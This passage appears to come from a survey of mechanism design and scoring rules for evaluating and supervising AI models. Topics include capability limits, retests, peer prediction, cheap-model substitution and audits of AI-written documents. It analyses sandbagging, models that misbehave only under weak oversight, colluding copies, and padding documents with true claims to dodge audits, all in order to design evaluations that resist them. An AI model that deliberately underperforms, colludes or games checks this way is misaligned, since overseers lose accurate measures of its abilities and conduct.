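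An adaptive benchmark that follows successes with harder questions could reward a model for failing early questions, if the model acts to maximize its chance of passing. Using one kind of task throughout and counting successes removes that incentive under Deb and Stewart's conditions. But those conditions require every acceptable model to be at least as good as every unacceptable one at every task, and a model that is better overall may still be worse at some tasks.

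## Hiding ability and faking ability

A candidate who fails a test on purpose is hiding an ability, and one who passes by guessing or by having seen the answers is faking one. Hiding is easier because any agent can leave a question blank, whereas an agent must be able to fake the evidence to appear more able than it is.

*Probabilistic Verification in Mechanism Design* (Ball and Kattwinkel, 2024) gives an example with two types of agent and one test. The able type passes whenever it tries, and the unable type always fails. A principal with one prize can give it to the able type alone by rewarding a pass. But the principal can't give it to the unable type alone, because an able agent who wants the prize will fail on purpose, and the principal can't see whether the agent tried. Researchers have observed AI models deliberately underperforming on evaluations, which is called *sandbagging*.

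### Who can pass as whom

In their framework for AI agents, Bergemann and colleagues assume that a model can hide a capability but can't fake one. They write $t \trianglerighteq \hat t$ if a model of type $t$ can pass every evaluation that type $\hat t$ can. A model that knows Python and Rust can pass as one that knows only Python, but not the other way around. A low score amounts to a claim to be weak even if the model never says so, and the model's answers in an interview, its record during a trial deployment, or its behavior in training can amount to the same claim.

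Under this order, every type can pass as itself. The order is also *transitive*, meaning that if A can pass as B and B can pass as C, then A can pass as C. This is reasonable if evidence of ability works like a certificate, which its holder can withhold but nobody can forge.

*Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design* (Green and Laffont, 1986) introduced the idea that an agent's true type limits what it can claim, and worked out when the *revelation principle* still holds under such limits. According to this principle, anything a principal can achieve with an elaborate procedure, it can also achieve by asking the agent for its type and making honesty the best answer. The proof starts with any procedure and the best strategy in it for each type of agent. A new procedure then asks the agent for its type and carries out that type's strategy on the agent's behalf. Lying gets the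 agent only what it could have got in the original procedure by copying another type's strategy, which was no better for it than its own.

The last step can fail if the order isn't transitive. In an example that Ball and Kattwinkel adapt from Green and Laffont, A can pass as B, B as C, and C as A, but no other disguise works. The principal wants to give a prize to A and B but not to C. If it rewards anyone who passes as A or B, C gets the prize by passing as A. It therefore has to reward only those who pass as B, so A can win only by lying. Transitivity rules out such cases. For a simple yes-or-no decision, *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data* (2020) proves this by giving each type the best result it could have reached by lying, after which no further lie can help. According to *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* (2021), finding the best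 procedure without the revelation principle is NP-hard even with two possible outcomes, so no efficient general method is known.

Ball and Kattwinkel trace the failure to an unstated assumption that an agent claiming to be A always faces the same test. If the principal can choose the test after hearing the claim, it can give B's test to agents who claim to be A. A passes that test and C doesn't, so A no longer needs to lie.

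### When an evaluation sets a limit

Bergemann and colleagues apply their framework to an evaluation that determines how much a model may do. Each situation calls for an action $\theta$, such as an amount to spend, and $\theta$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Only the model sees $\theta$. The designer wants the action to equal $\theta$, while the model wants it to equal $\theta + b$, where $b$ is the model's *bias*. Each side's loss is the squared distance between the action taken and the one it wants. The model's ability $c$ is the highest action it can take, and after the evaluation the designer sets a limit $\bar a$ on its actions.

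Suppose first that the designer knows the model's ability and bias. Raising the limit slightly matters only when the model wants to exceed it, which happens when $\theta$ is above $\bar a - b$. If $\theta$ is also above $\bar a$, the extra room brings the action closer to what the designer wants. If $\theta$ is between $\bar a - b$ and $\bar a$, the action moves further away. For limits no lower than the bias, the average gain to the designer per unit of extra room is

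$$(1-\bar a)^2 - b^2,$$

which is zero at $\bar a = 1-b$. More biased models should therefore have tighter limits. A limit above the model's ability has no effect, so the ideal limit is $\min\{c,\,1-b\}$.

Suppose a weak model has ability 0.6 and no bias, and a strong model has ability 1 and a bias of 0.5. The ideal limits are 0.6 for the weak model and 0.5 for the strong one. If the designer sets these limits based on an evaluation, the strong model does better by scoring low.

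| What the strong model does | Its own average loss | The designer's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Shows its ability and gets a limit of 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.083 |
| Passes as weak and gets a limit of 0.6 | 0.243 | 0.088 |
| Passes as weak when weak models have no limit | 0.042 | 0.167 |

The last row shows why a model that lies about its ability may then disobey. A limit of 0.6 seems unnecessary for a model that can't go above 0.6 anyway, so the designer might just tell weak models to do their best. A strong model that passed as weak could then take actions up to 1, which no weak model could have taken. This is why Bergemann and colleagues require a mechanism to deter lying and disobeying together. In the example, the designer can write down the limit of 0.6, which doesn't restrict an honest weak model and removes most of what a strong one gains by lying.

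To remove the rest, the designer has to make sure the limit never falls as measured ability rises. In the example, this means giving both models the same limit. If strong and weak models are equally common, the best shared limit is 0.6. If 81% of models are strong, it is 0.55, which prevents weak models from doing some useful things.

The general result depends on how bias changes with ability:

- **Bias falls as ability rises.** The ideal limit rises with ability, so an able model gains nothing by hiding. A weak, biased model would like to pass as strong but can't. The designer does as well as if it knew every model's ability and bias.
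- **Bias rises with ability.** The evaluation is worthless, because one limit for everyone does just as well. If that limit restricts anyone, it equals 1 minus the square root of the average squared bias among the models able to exceed it.

For example, if ability $c$ is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1 and bias is $0.4c - 0.1$, the best single limit is about 0.75, which doesn't affect models with ability below 0.75. The strongest model would ideally have a limit of 0.7, but no evaluation can impose this without giving the model a reason to score lower. If models of intermediate ability are the most biased, the best policy gives many of them the same limit and relaxes it for the most able models, which can prove their ability and therefore their lower bias.

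The safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which Bergemann and colleagues quote, all require stronger safeguards or safety arguments for more capable models. Where those safeguards restrict what a model may do, they act as a limit that falls as ability rises, so a model can get more access by scoring low. The model doesn't need to understand this, because if developers retrain or remove the models they catch misbehaving, the remaining models may include some that misbehave only when oversight is weak.

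The example lets the designer set limits but not reward honesty, although the general framework allows both. The strong model gains 0.09 by passing as weak, so a bonus of 0.1 for showing its ability would make honesty its best choice, even with a limit of 0.5. The weak model can't collect the bonus because it can't pass the harder evaluation. A large enough bonus always exists if types differ in ability and none can fake ability it lacks, because the framework's condition for honest reporting fails only when types can imitate one another in a circle. But the model has to value the bonus on the same scale as getting its way.

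The example also assumes that a model's ability reveals its bias. If two equally able models can differ in bias, the more biased one can claim to be the less biased one. Bergemann and colleagues study this case separately and find that, as long as no bias is too large, a single limit is again at least as good as any menu of permitted actions. Tian also assumes that agents can hide capabilities but not fake them, and notes that an agent's objectives and beliefs need not be verifiable.

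### Guesses, memorized answers and grading errors

The assumption that models can't fake ability is plausible for a long task whose result the evaluator can check, such as writing a working program, but less so for a short multiple-choice test. Suppose the pass mark is 60%, an able model answers 90% of four-option questions correctly, and an unable one guesses. A second unable model has memorized the answers to 60% of a large question bank and guesses the rest, so its average score is 70%, which is above the pass mark.

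| Number of questions | Guesser passes | Memorizer passes | Able model passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10.4% | 83.7% | 99.1% |
| 10 | 2.0% | 85.0% | 99.8% |
| 20 | 0.09% | 88.7% | 99.99% |

Adding questions makes a guesser less likely to pass, because lucky guesses are independent and a long run of them is unlikely. But it makes the memorizer more likely to pass, because its average is above the pass mark. With enough questions, a pass mark of 80% would catch this memorizer, but not one that knew more of the question bank. A model that had memorized about 87% of the answers would score as well as an able model that had never seen the questions, so no pass mark would separate them. New questions would help, because the memorizer would have to guess all the answers.

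Grading errors can make a model look as if it is hiding or faking ability. If a grader accepts one wrong answer in ten at random, a model that is always wrong scores about 10%, and a longer test exposes it. But if the grader accepts any answer that is long and confident, an incapable model that writes this way can pass every question, no matter how many are added.

None of this makes it harder for a model to hide its ability. A high score on new, correctly graded questions is good evidence of ability, but a low score isn't good evidence of inability, because a capable model can deliberately fail a test of any length.

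### From perfect tests to no test at all

Ball and Kattwinkel's general model covers these cases by letting each type pass each test with some probability. The principal hears the agent's claim and chooses a test. The agent then privately decides whether to try, so any type can fail on purpose. The framework of Bergemann and colleagues corresponds to the case where every probability is 0 or 1 and transitivity holds.

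The types' probabilities of passing determine whether a contract can separate them. As with contract B, an agent that passes with probability $x$ accepts only if the penalty for failing is less than $x/(1-x)$ times the reward for passing.

On the 20-question test, a penalty of one thousandth of the reward deters the guesser, but deterring the memorizer takes a penalty of about 7.8 times the reward. The able model would accept a contract with either penalty. But a model that has memorized the whole question bank always passes, so raising the penalty would deter the able model before it deterred that one.

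The impossibility theorem applies when all of the principal's tests have this kind of weakness. The principal can test a forecast only against what happens, and an informed agent expects to do no better on that test than an uninformed agent with the same belief.

Between the two extremes, the principal's position can improve gradually. Ball and Kattwinkel work out the best prices for a seller who can imperfectly check which market segment a buyer belongs to. The seller charges more to segments that value the product more. A buyer who falsely claims to belong to a lower-priced segment might get the lower price, or might fail the check and get nothing. At the best prices, this risk exactly cancels the benefit of lying. As the checks become more accurate, the seller can charge each segment closer to what the product is worth to it.

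This works because a failed check leaves the buyer worse off. The same is true when an evaluation sets a model's limit. Suppose the weak model is now the biased one, with a bias and an ideal limit of 0.5, and the strong model is unbiased, with a limit of 1. The weak model's loss falls from 0.333 to 0.243 if it can pass as strong. If failing the harder test merely returns it to a limit of 0.5, it loses nothing by trying, so it will try however small its chance of passing. If failing reduces its limit to 0, its loss is 1.083, and it will try only if its chance of passing is above about 89%. That would easily deter the guesser, but would only narrowly deter the memorizer, whose chance of passing is 88.7%.

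In this example, faking does little damage. A weak model with a limit of 1 still can't take actions above 0.6, so the designer's loss rises only from 0.083 to 0.088. Outside the example, a model with too much access might attempt tasks it can't do and make harmful mistakes.

Ball and Kattwinkel point out that if punishments could be arbitrarily severe, imperfect tests would be almost as good as perfect ones. But in their application, honest agents always pass. An able model that fails one test in a hundred would risk the same punishment, so it might claim less ability than it has.

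In their model, one test is better than another at identifying able models if able models pass it more often and every other type passes it less often. By this standard, 20 questions are better than five when the only unable candidates are guessers. They are not better when some candidates are memorizers, because memorizers also pass the longer test more often.

### Checking claims with occasional retests

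A principal that can't test every agent can ask them all to report their own ability and then test a few. *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* (Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat, 2026) studies this arrangement for agents who always want a higher grade. Its example is a home exam in which students report their own scores and can cheat freely, but the teacher can call some of them in to repeat the exam.

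In their scheme, anyone who claims a score at or below a cutoff $\gamma$ gets $\gamma$ without a retest. Anyone who claims a higher score $s$ gets $s$, but faces a retest with probability

$$\frac{s-\gamma}{s+\xi},$$

where $\xi$ is the largest penalty the teacher can impose. A student whose retest contradicts the claim gets $-\xi$. If the cutoff is 0.5 and there are no penalties below zero, the teacher retests 44% of students who claim 0.9. A student who lies about having 0.9 then expects $0.56 \times 0.9 \approx 0.5$, which is what the student could have had without lying. If the teacher can impose a penalty of 1, retesting 21% is enough.

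The drawback is that every student below 0.5 gets 0.5. A lower cutoff makes the grades more accurate but requires more retests. Meir and colleagues prove that, when retests are perfectly accurate, no other scheme can give more accurate grades with fewer retests while keeping honesty optimal, never grading an honest student below their true score, and respecting the same maximum penalty. When retests are noisy, a mismatch no longer proves that the student lied, so Meir and colleagues use proper scoring rules to set the grades instead.

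An evaluator could use the same approach with AI models that state their own success rates, but the retest needs new questions, since a model that has memorized the old ones would pass again. Retests work only against exaggeration, because a model that prefers a low grade can claim a low score and then match it by failing the retest on purpose.

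## Scoring agents against one another

A retest takes effort and requires questions that the principal can grade. With a second agent, the principal can compare the two agents' reports, so an uninformed agent plays against both nature and a rival who may know the truth.

In the single-agent proof, a 50% chance of the event gives the agent the same odds as nature picking a 10% or a 90% chance at random. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *Comparative Testing of Experts*, trace the success of ignorant experts to this step. The step fails when the agent has a well-informed rival, who knows whether nature chose 10% or 90% and reports that number. If the agent's payment depends on the rival's report, the random pick no longer gives the agent the same odds as a plain 50% chance.

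### Paying for the difference between two scores

*Screening of Informed and Uninformed Experts* turns this into a contract. The principal pays each agent its own Brier score, minus the rival's score, plus a small bonus $\varepsilon$. If the true probability is $p$ and the agents report $f_1$ and $f_2$, the first agent's expected payment is

$$(f_2 - p)^2 - (f_1 - p)^2 + \varepsilon.$$

An informed agent reports $p$ and expects at least $\varepsilon$, whatever the rival does. It can't change the rival's score, so reporting $p$ is still its best choice. An uninformed agent with an informed rival expects $\varepsilon - (f_1-p)^2$, which is positive only if its report happens to be close to $p$.

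Suppose the bonus is 0.1 and an uninformed agent thinks the probability could be 0.1 or 0.9. It expects the following against an informed rival.

| Report | If the truth is 0.9 | If the truth is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | −0.54 |
| 0.5 | −0.06 | −0.06 |
| 0.9 or 0.1, by coin flip | −0.22 | −0.22 |

An agent that judges every report by its worst case refuses. Flipping a coin, which rescued the uninformed agent in the single-agent example, now makes things worse, because the loss grows with the square of the distance from the truth. For this agent, the bonus has to be below 0.16, a quarter of the squared distance between 0.1 and 0.9. (The paper's proof uses half the squared distance, which is too much. With a bonus of 0.32, a report of 0.5 would gain 0.16 in both cases.)

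One observation is enough, because the screening happens when the agents decide whether to sign. If only one signs, the principal concludes that it is informed and can offer it another contract that rewards honesty. If both sign, the score differences cancel and the principal always pays 0.2 in total. Each agent's payment still varies a lot. An informed agent that reports 0.9 against a rival's 0.5 receives 0.34 if the event happens and loses 0.46 if it doesn't, so strict limited liability rules out this contract too.

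Unlike an entry fee, the contract doesn't deter an agent who knows that a coin is fair. That agent reports 0.5 and expects a payoff of at least 0.1. An uninformed agent might make the same report, but it risks facing a rival who knows that the coin is biased.

This fear can deter agents from signing even if they are not extremely cautious. For example, an agent might consider 0.1 and 0.9 equally likely and expect an uninformed rival to report 0.5, as it would itself. If it thinks the rival is informed with probability $\lambda$, its expected payoff from signing is $0.1 - 0.16\lambda$, so it refuses when $\lambda$ is above 62.5%. If the bonus is 0.01 instead of 0.1, it refuses when $\lambda$ is above 6.25%.

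The contract can also pick out the better informed of two agents when neither knows the exact probability. Suppose one agent knows it to within 0.05 and the other to within 0.2, and each reports the middle of its range. Against a rival that reports the truth, the first agent loses at most 0.0025 before the bonus, and the second at most 0.04. Any bonus between these two numbers attracts only the first agent.

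But the right bonus depends on the pair of agents. A bonus of 0.1 deters a cautious agent only if the probabilities it considers possible span more than about 0.63, so an agent that has narrowed them to between 0.6 and 0.8 accepts the contract. The paper suggests asking the agents which forecasts they find plausible, but an agent that foresaw the purpose of the question would exaggerate its uncertainty to get a larger bonus. A tiny bonus deters more agents, but it leaves an informed agent almost nothing to gain against an equally informed rival unless the principal scales up all the payments, including the losses.

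The contract also fails if the agents give identical forecasts. Two uninformed agents that both report 0.5 collect 0.1 each with no risk. The contract works only if each agent believes that the other might know more and so might give a different forecast.

### Comparing long records

With many outcomes, the principal can compare the agents' records. *Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) extends the calibration test to several forecasters with a *cross-calibration* test, which groups the days by the combination of forecasts. Suppose that on 1,000 days one forecaster gives a 40% chance of rain and another gives 30%. The share of those days with rain can't match both forecasts, so at least one forecaster must fail if the disagreement continues.

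A forecaster who knows the true probabilities is certain to pass in the long run, whatever other forecasters do. An ignorant forecaster tested alongside that expert can pass only by staying close to the expert's forecasts on all but finitely many days. Feinberg and Stewart prove that any strategy for doing so fails for all but a small set of possible truths. "Small" is meant in a topological sense, and such a set can still have probability one.

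Al-Najjar and Weinstein's simpler test multiplies together the probabilities that each forecaster gave to what happened, and picks the forecaster with the larger product. If an event happens on 18 of 20 days, a forecaster who always said 0.9 beats one who always said 0.5 by a factor of about 1,570. When one of the two is informed, either the test picks the informed forecaster or the other's forecasts were nearly as good, and a fixed number of periods is enough for this.

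*Manipulability of Comparative Tests* (Sandroni and Olszewski, 2009) reaches the opposite conclusion, showing that two uninformed forecasters can both pass a comparative test without coordinating, even with unlimited data. The main difference is whether an informed forecaster takes part. An impostor compared with an informed forecaster has to match reports that follow the truth, while impostors compared only with each other have just each other's guesses to match.

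Feinberg and Stewart also have a result for the case with no informed forecaster. They make the test stricter by giving neighboring forecast ranges no shared boundary. Two ignorant forecasters can then both pass only on a small set of outcome sequences. But the stricter test also fails some truthful forecasters. For example, suppose the true probabilities are always just below 10% and approach it over time. The long-run frequency is then exactly 10%, which belongs to the next range up, so a forecaster who correctly said "below 10%" every day fails.

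The strict test also requires that the forecasters not coordinate their random choices. If they can, they act as one forecaster and both pass.

### When nobody observes the outcome

Sometimes the principal never learns the truth, or learns it too late to base payment on it. *Monitoring experts* (Azrieli, 2021) gives as examples a proposal to reduce global warming and a referee's judgment of a paper. The principal can still hire several experts and pay them for agreeing with one another. Employers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, can do this by assigning the same task to several workers and paying only for matching answers.

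Suppose "yes" and "no" are equally likely to be correct, and an agent earns 10 when its answer matches another agent's. If the other agent is right 80% of the time, an agent that guesses at random will match it half the time and earn 5 on average. If the agent instead works to become 80% accurate, and the two make independent errors, their answers will match 68% of the time and it will earn 6.8 on average. It therefore gains from working if the effort costs less than 1.8.

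This fails if the correct answer is "yes" 80% of the time. An agent that always says "yes" then also matches 68% of the time, without doing any work, so the principal has to pay more for matching on "no". Azrieli proves that in a model with two possible answers, the cheapest contract that gets the experts to work pays them only when all their reports agree.

The experts can still collect the full 10 by always giving the same answer. Azrieli replies that experts who can't communicate may find it hard to coordinate on an answer, so the truth becomes the natural choice. This is less reassuring for two copies of a language model, which may have the same default answer without communicating.

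*Peer prediction* replaces the exact match with a scoring rule. An agent's report implies a forecast of what another agent will report, and the principal scores that forecast against the other agent's actual report. Bergemann and colleagues give an example with two agents and a state that is 0 or 1 with equal probability. In state 1, both agents receive the signal H. In state 0, one agent, chosen at random, receives L and the other receives H. An agent with L therefore knows the other has H, while an agent with H believes the other has H with probability 2/3. Scoring these beliefs with a version of the Brier score gives the following payments.

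| | Other agent reports H | Other agent reports L |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reports H | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| Agent reports L | 1 | −1 |

If the other agent is honest, an agent with H expects 5/9 from reporting H and 1/3 from reporting L. An agent with L expects 1 from reporting L and 7/9 from reporting H. Honesty is better by 2/9 in both cases, although nobody checks the state.

In this example, the designer also wants both agents to take action 1 in state 1 and action 0 in state 0, but each agent always prefers action 1. The designer adds a reward that exactly cancels this preference, and makes the reward infinitely negative for any action other than the one it prescribes. The agents then report honestly and take the prescribed actions.

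Bergemann and colleagues prove that this method can implement any behavior the agents are capable of, as long as there are finitely many types and each has different beliefs about the other agents. It can elicit abilities and preferences as well as knowledge, even when a weak agent is free to claim to be strong. The proof relies on rewards being free and unbounded. If one type believes the other agent will report H with probability 0.50 and another type believes the probability is 0.51, the squared distance between their beliefs is only 0.0002, so the designer has to multiply the score by 5,000 to be sure of outweighing a benefit of 1 from lying. A designer can scale a training reward that much, but not a permission. The designer also has to know what each type believes about the others, which is a demanding requirement when the agents are AI models.

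### Peer prediction with language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, get these beliefs from another language model, which they call the expert, though it can be much weaker than the models under test. The expert estimates how likely one model's answer is, first without and then with another model's answer to the same question. The model that supplied the extra answer earns

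$$\log P(\text{target's answer} \mid \text{source's answer}) - \log P(\text{target's answer}).$$

If seeing the source's answer raises the expert's probability from 0.2 to 0.5, the source scores about 0.92. If it lowers the probability to 0.1, the source scores about −0.69. If the probability doesn't change, the score is 0. Qiu and colleagues prove that honest answers form an equilibrium when all the models share the same prior beliefs, and that no other equilibrium gives any model a higher score. When their priors differ, this holds approximately if the pool of models is large and varied enough.

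Tests of the method covered about 37,000 questions in 85 subjects. In one experiment, training a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on 50,000 deceptive answers reduced its accuracy. Training it afterward on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one with the higher peer score recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. Asking a model with 7 billion parameters to judge the answers directly worked less well.

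The method also ranked models by ability. Llama models with 405 billion parameters tended to score higher than those with 70 billion, which tended to score higher than those with 8 billion. But the correlation between peer scores and accuracy varied by subject: it was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

A weak expert often worked better than a strong one. Qiu and colleagues suggest that an expert that can't solve a problem relies more on the answer it sees, so a misleading answer harms its prediction more and earns a lower score. The pattern is uneven, though. In a comparison of honest and deceptive copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, the honest copy scored higher on 77% of questions with a 1.5-billion-parameter expert, but on only 44% with a 3-billion-parameter one.

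Whether honesty scores higher than lying also depends on how many models lie. In a group of four copies of one model, scored with a 7-billion-parameter expert, lying scored higher when two or more copies lied. With a much smaller expert, honesty still scored higher when two copies lied, and results were mixed when three did. Qiu and colleagues also tested models from different families, to check that the method wasn't just rewarding honest models for sounding alike, and small experts still did well. However, their theorems cover only a model that lies on its own, and the researchers leave collusion as an open problem.

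### When the agents are copies

Two copies of a model can make the same mistake without colluding. Suppose two models each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly. On some questions they give the same answer because they share its source, such as a false claim in their training data. On the rest, they answer independently. The last column gives the average peer score if the expert has no idea what the answer is but knows how often the models agree.

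| Questions with a shared source | Models agree | Correct when they agree | Average peer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 94% | 0.07 |
| Half | 84% | 86% | 0.25 |
| All | 100% | 80% | 0.69 |

Agreement between fully independent models is good evidence that they are right, but agreement between identical models leaves the principal's confidence at its initial 80%. Identical models nevertheless earn about ten times the peer score of independent ones. Five independent models that agree are right 99.9% of the time, while five identical ones are still right only 80% of the time.

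Subtracting the expert's initial prediction keeps models from earning a reward by all answering "yes" every time, because the expert learns to expect that answer. But models that share a misconception the expert doesn't anticipate earn as much as models that share knowledge. The theorem by Qiu and colleagues doesn't rule this out, because they define an honest answer as whatever the agent privately concluded, even if it is false.

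Observing the outcome doesn't fully solve the problem either. Kavaler and Smorodinsky (2017) point out in *On comparison of expert* that any test that treats two forecasters alike must be inconclusive if their forecasts always agree. Under the contract that pays for score differences, two copies with the same information each receive the bonus, whether they know the answer or not. The principal can still score each forecast against the outcome, but that is the same as testing a single agent.

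An equilibrium also offers less protection when the agents are copies of one model, because it only rules out gains from one agent changing its behavior alone. Two copies with the same prompt tend to change together, and training that updates their shared weights changes both at once. Both may therefore give the same wrong answer if they gain by doing so together, even though neither would gain by doing so alone.

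Sampling answers at random makes two copies of a model disagree more often, but it doesn't give either copy new information. Giving them different documents or tools does, because each may then learn something the other can't guess. Errors might also be more independent between models from different developers, unless the models learned from much of the same text.

The principal can use questions with known answers to measure how often two models are wrong together. Qiu and colleagues already recommend using a small set of such questions to choose the expert, and the same set would work here. If each model is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions, two models with independent errors would both be wrong on about 4% of them, and two identical models on 20%.

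## Paying for work that cannot be fully checked

A contract can pay only for what the principal observes. The principal can fully check the answer to a question when the correct answer is known, but most of the work that people delegate to AI models can't be checked this way. Bergemann and colleagues classify what a designer can achieve by how precisely the designer measures the agent's action and the facts that determine which action is right. For a model that repairs software, the action is the patch it applies, and the main fact is which flaw the program had.

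| | Facts not measured | Facts measured coarsely | Facts measured exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Action not measured** | Rewards achieve nothing | Rewards for forecasts, as far as the rough measurement can test them | Rewards for honest forecasts, which don't reveal preferences or abilities |
| **Action measured coarsely** | Rewards for broad kinds of action | Rewards for broad kinds of action and result | Rewards for broad kinds of action that vary with the facts |
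| **Action measured exactly** | A reward for each action, the same whatever the facts | A reward for each action that varies with a rough measure of the facts | A separate price for every combination, which gives the designer its ideal outcome |

The table already allows rewards of any size, so a designer whose case falls in one of the weaker cells can't move to a stronger one by increasing the reward.

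To see what measuring the facts adds, suppose again that the right action is $\theta$ and a biased model prefers $\theta + b$. A designer who knows $b$ needs to measure only the action $a$. If it charges the model $2b$ per unit of action, the model's payoff is

$$-(a-\theta-b)^2 - 2ba,$$

which is highest at $a = \theta$. But a designer who doesn't know the bias has to guess. If it sets the charge for a bias of 0.25, a model with a bias of 0.5 still overshoots by 0.25, and an unbiased model undershoots by the same amount. A designer who can also measure $\theta$ can charge for the error itself. A charge of $9(a-\theta)^2$ shrinks the overshoot to a tenth of the bias, however large the bias is.

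### A cheap model at a strong model's price

Customers of an AI company usually can't see which model answered them, so the company can save money by substituting a cheaper one. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found such substitution hard to detect from the responses alone. The paper treats it as a hidden action because the company chooses the model after the customer has set the terms.

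Suppose a customer pays 10 for work that passes a quick check. The strong model costs the provider 4 per task and passes 95% of the time, while the cheap one costs 1 and passes 70% of the time. The provider then expects

$$0.95 \times 10 - 4 = 5.5 \quad\text{or}\quad 0.70 \times 10 - 1 = 6,$$

and uses the cheap model. Now let the customer inspect half of the passes with a stricter test, and pay nothing for work that fails it. If the cheap model fails this test 60% of the time and the strong one never does, the cheap model earns only

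$$0.70 \times (1 - 0.5 \times 0.6) \times 10 - 1 = 3.9.$$

The provider now prefers the strong model, and would still prefer it (barely) if that model failed a third of its inspections.

Inspection also lets the customer pay less. Without it, the price has to reach 12 before the strong model's higher pass rate covers its extra cost.

| Passes inspected | Lowest price at which the provider uses the strong model | Customer's average cost if an inspection costs 1 | Customer's average cost if an inspection costs 10 |
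|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 11.40 | 11.40 |
| Half | 6.52 | 6.67 | 10.95 |
| All | 4.48 | 5.20 | 13.75 |

None of these contracts screens out a provider that has only the cheap model. At a price of 10 with half the passes inspected, that provider still makes 3.9 and accepts. The customer needs a penalty to turn it away, as with contract B. A charge of 8 for failing either check would leave it with an expected loss of 0.18, while a provider using the strong model would still make 5.1. Saig and colleagues rule out such charges by assuming that payments are never negative.

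### Using a cheap check to decide on a costly one

In an *adaptive contract*, the customer sees the result of a cheap check and then decides, by a rule fixed in advance, whether to pay for a better one. Saig and colleagues show that the cost of inspection can use up all the value of a deal. In their example, a strong model costs the provider 1 and produces work worth 2, while a weak one costs nothing and produces nothing. The customer can tell them apart only by paying 1 for an inspection. Since the customer must also pay the provider 1 for the strong model, the customer gains nothing, even though the work is worth more than it costs to produce.

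The customer can reduce the cost of inspection by inspecting jobs at random. It could inspect one job in a hundred and pay 100 for each inspected job that turns out well. The provider still expects to earn 1, but the customer now spends only 0.01 on inspection and keeps 0.99. Inspecting one job in a thousand and paying 1,000 saves even more. Saig and colleagues prove that whenever the customer needs a costly inspection, it can save more by inspecting less often and paying more, so there is no best contract. They regard near-optimal contracts as impractical because no customer has an unlimited budget and even a slightly cautious provider would refuse such a gamble. Training rewards aren't limited by a budget, but a model rewarded once in a thousand attempts learns slowly.

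They consider two restrictions that rule this out. First, an inspection may lower the payment but never raise it, as in the example with a price of 10. Second, the customer can't commit to a rate of inspection. The second is a serious limitation, because inspecting work that always turns out to be good wastes money, and a customer who trusts the deterrent will be tempted to stop. If good work failed one inspection in ten and the price of the work was 10, each inspection would save the customer 1 on average, so the customer would be willing to inspect only if an inspection cost no more than 1.

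Saig and colleagues also calculated the best contracts for real models, using benchmark data. In the first case, the provider could use GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o Mini or GPT-4o to answer questions. The cheap check was whether the answer was longer than 250 characters, and the costly one was whether human annotators preferred it to an answer from GPT-4 Turbo. Under the best contract, the customer pays \$0.03 for a long answer without running the costly check. The customer runs that check on short answers and pays \$0.47 for those that annotators prefer. Assuming an answer that annotators prefer is worth \$2, the customer gains \$1.00 on average, 14% more than with the best contract that doesn't adapt.

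Answer length helps distinguish the two models because GPT-4o Mini tends to write longer answers than GPT-4o. However, the calculation takes each model's answer lengths as fixed. A provider that knew the contract could tell GPT-4o Mini to be brief, so that more of its answers could earn the 47 cents.

The second case tested six OpenAI models on SWE-Bench, a benchmark of real software bugs. The customer first tries the model on two bugs and can then try it on eight more. When tests are cheap, the best contract has the customer run the larger set after two successes. As tests become more expensive, the customer runs the larger set only after two failures, and eventually not at all. Switching to failures makes sense if the strong model rarely fails twice, because the customer then rarely pays for the larger set. For these data, the best combination was 3 tests followed by 17.

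### Padding a document

An agent can sometimes weaken an inspection without breaking any rule. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) studies audits that check a few randomly chosen claims in an AI-written document and pass the document if all of them have support. If a document contains two false claims and the auditor checks five claims, the AI can make the false ones harder to find by adding true ones.

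| Claims in the document | Chance that the audit misses both false claims | Penalty needed to deter the author, as a multiple of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% | 0.3 |
| 20 | 55% | 1.2 |
| 40 | 76% | 3.2 |
| 80 | 88% | 7.2 |

If half of all documents are sound, a pass raises the probability that a document is sound to 82% if it has 10 claims, but to only 53% if it has 80. Checking half of the claims instead of a fixed number would keep the chance of missing both false claims in an unsound document below 25%, but the auditor would have to check 40 claims in the longest document. Limiting document length would require less checking.

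### Advice about a choice

When a principal acts on advice, it learns how the chosen option turned out but not how the rejected one would have. Suppose project A has a 60% chance of earning 10, project B has a 5% chance, and only the adviser knows these odds. The principal asks for a recommendation and a forecast, follows the recommendation, and pays one minus the forecast's Brier score. An honest forecast earns an expected 0.76 for A and 0.95 for B, because B's failure is easier to predict, so the adviser recommends B even though it is the worse project.

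Asking for forecasts of both projects doesn't help. If the principal picks the project with the better forecast, the adviser can say 1% for A and 5% for B. The forecast for B is honest and earns a high score, and nobody tests the one for A.

In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that a payment rule avoids this problem only if the adviser in effect holds shares in the principal's project. The principal can give or sell the adviser these shares, but the number must never be negative, since an adviser who profits from failure has a reason to recommend actions that lead to it. The same holds with several advisers, none of whom may bet against the project.

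A fixed share is enough to make the adviser recommend the best option. To get a forecast as well, the principal can offer shares at rising prices and see how many the adviser buys. One such rule, adapted from their simplest example, pays

$$\frac{1}{100}\left(\hat\mu\,y - \frac{\hat\mu^2}{2}\right),$$

where $\hat\mu$ is the profit the adviser predicts and $y$ is the actual profit. An adviser who predicts 6 buys 6% of the project for 0.18. If the true expected profit is $\mu$, the best prediction is $\hat\mu = \mu$, and the adviser then expects $\mu^2/200$. This is 0.18 for project A and about 0.001 for B, so the adviser recommends A and predicts its average profit honestly.

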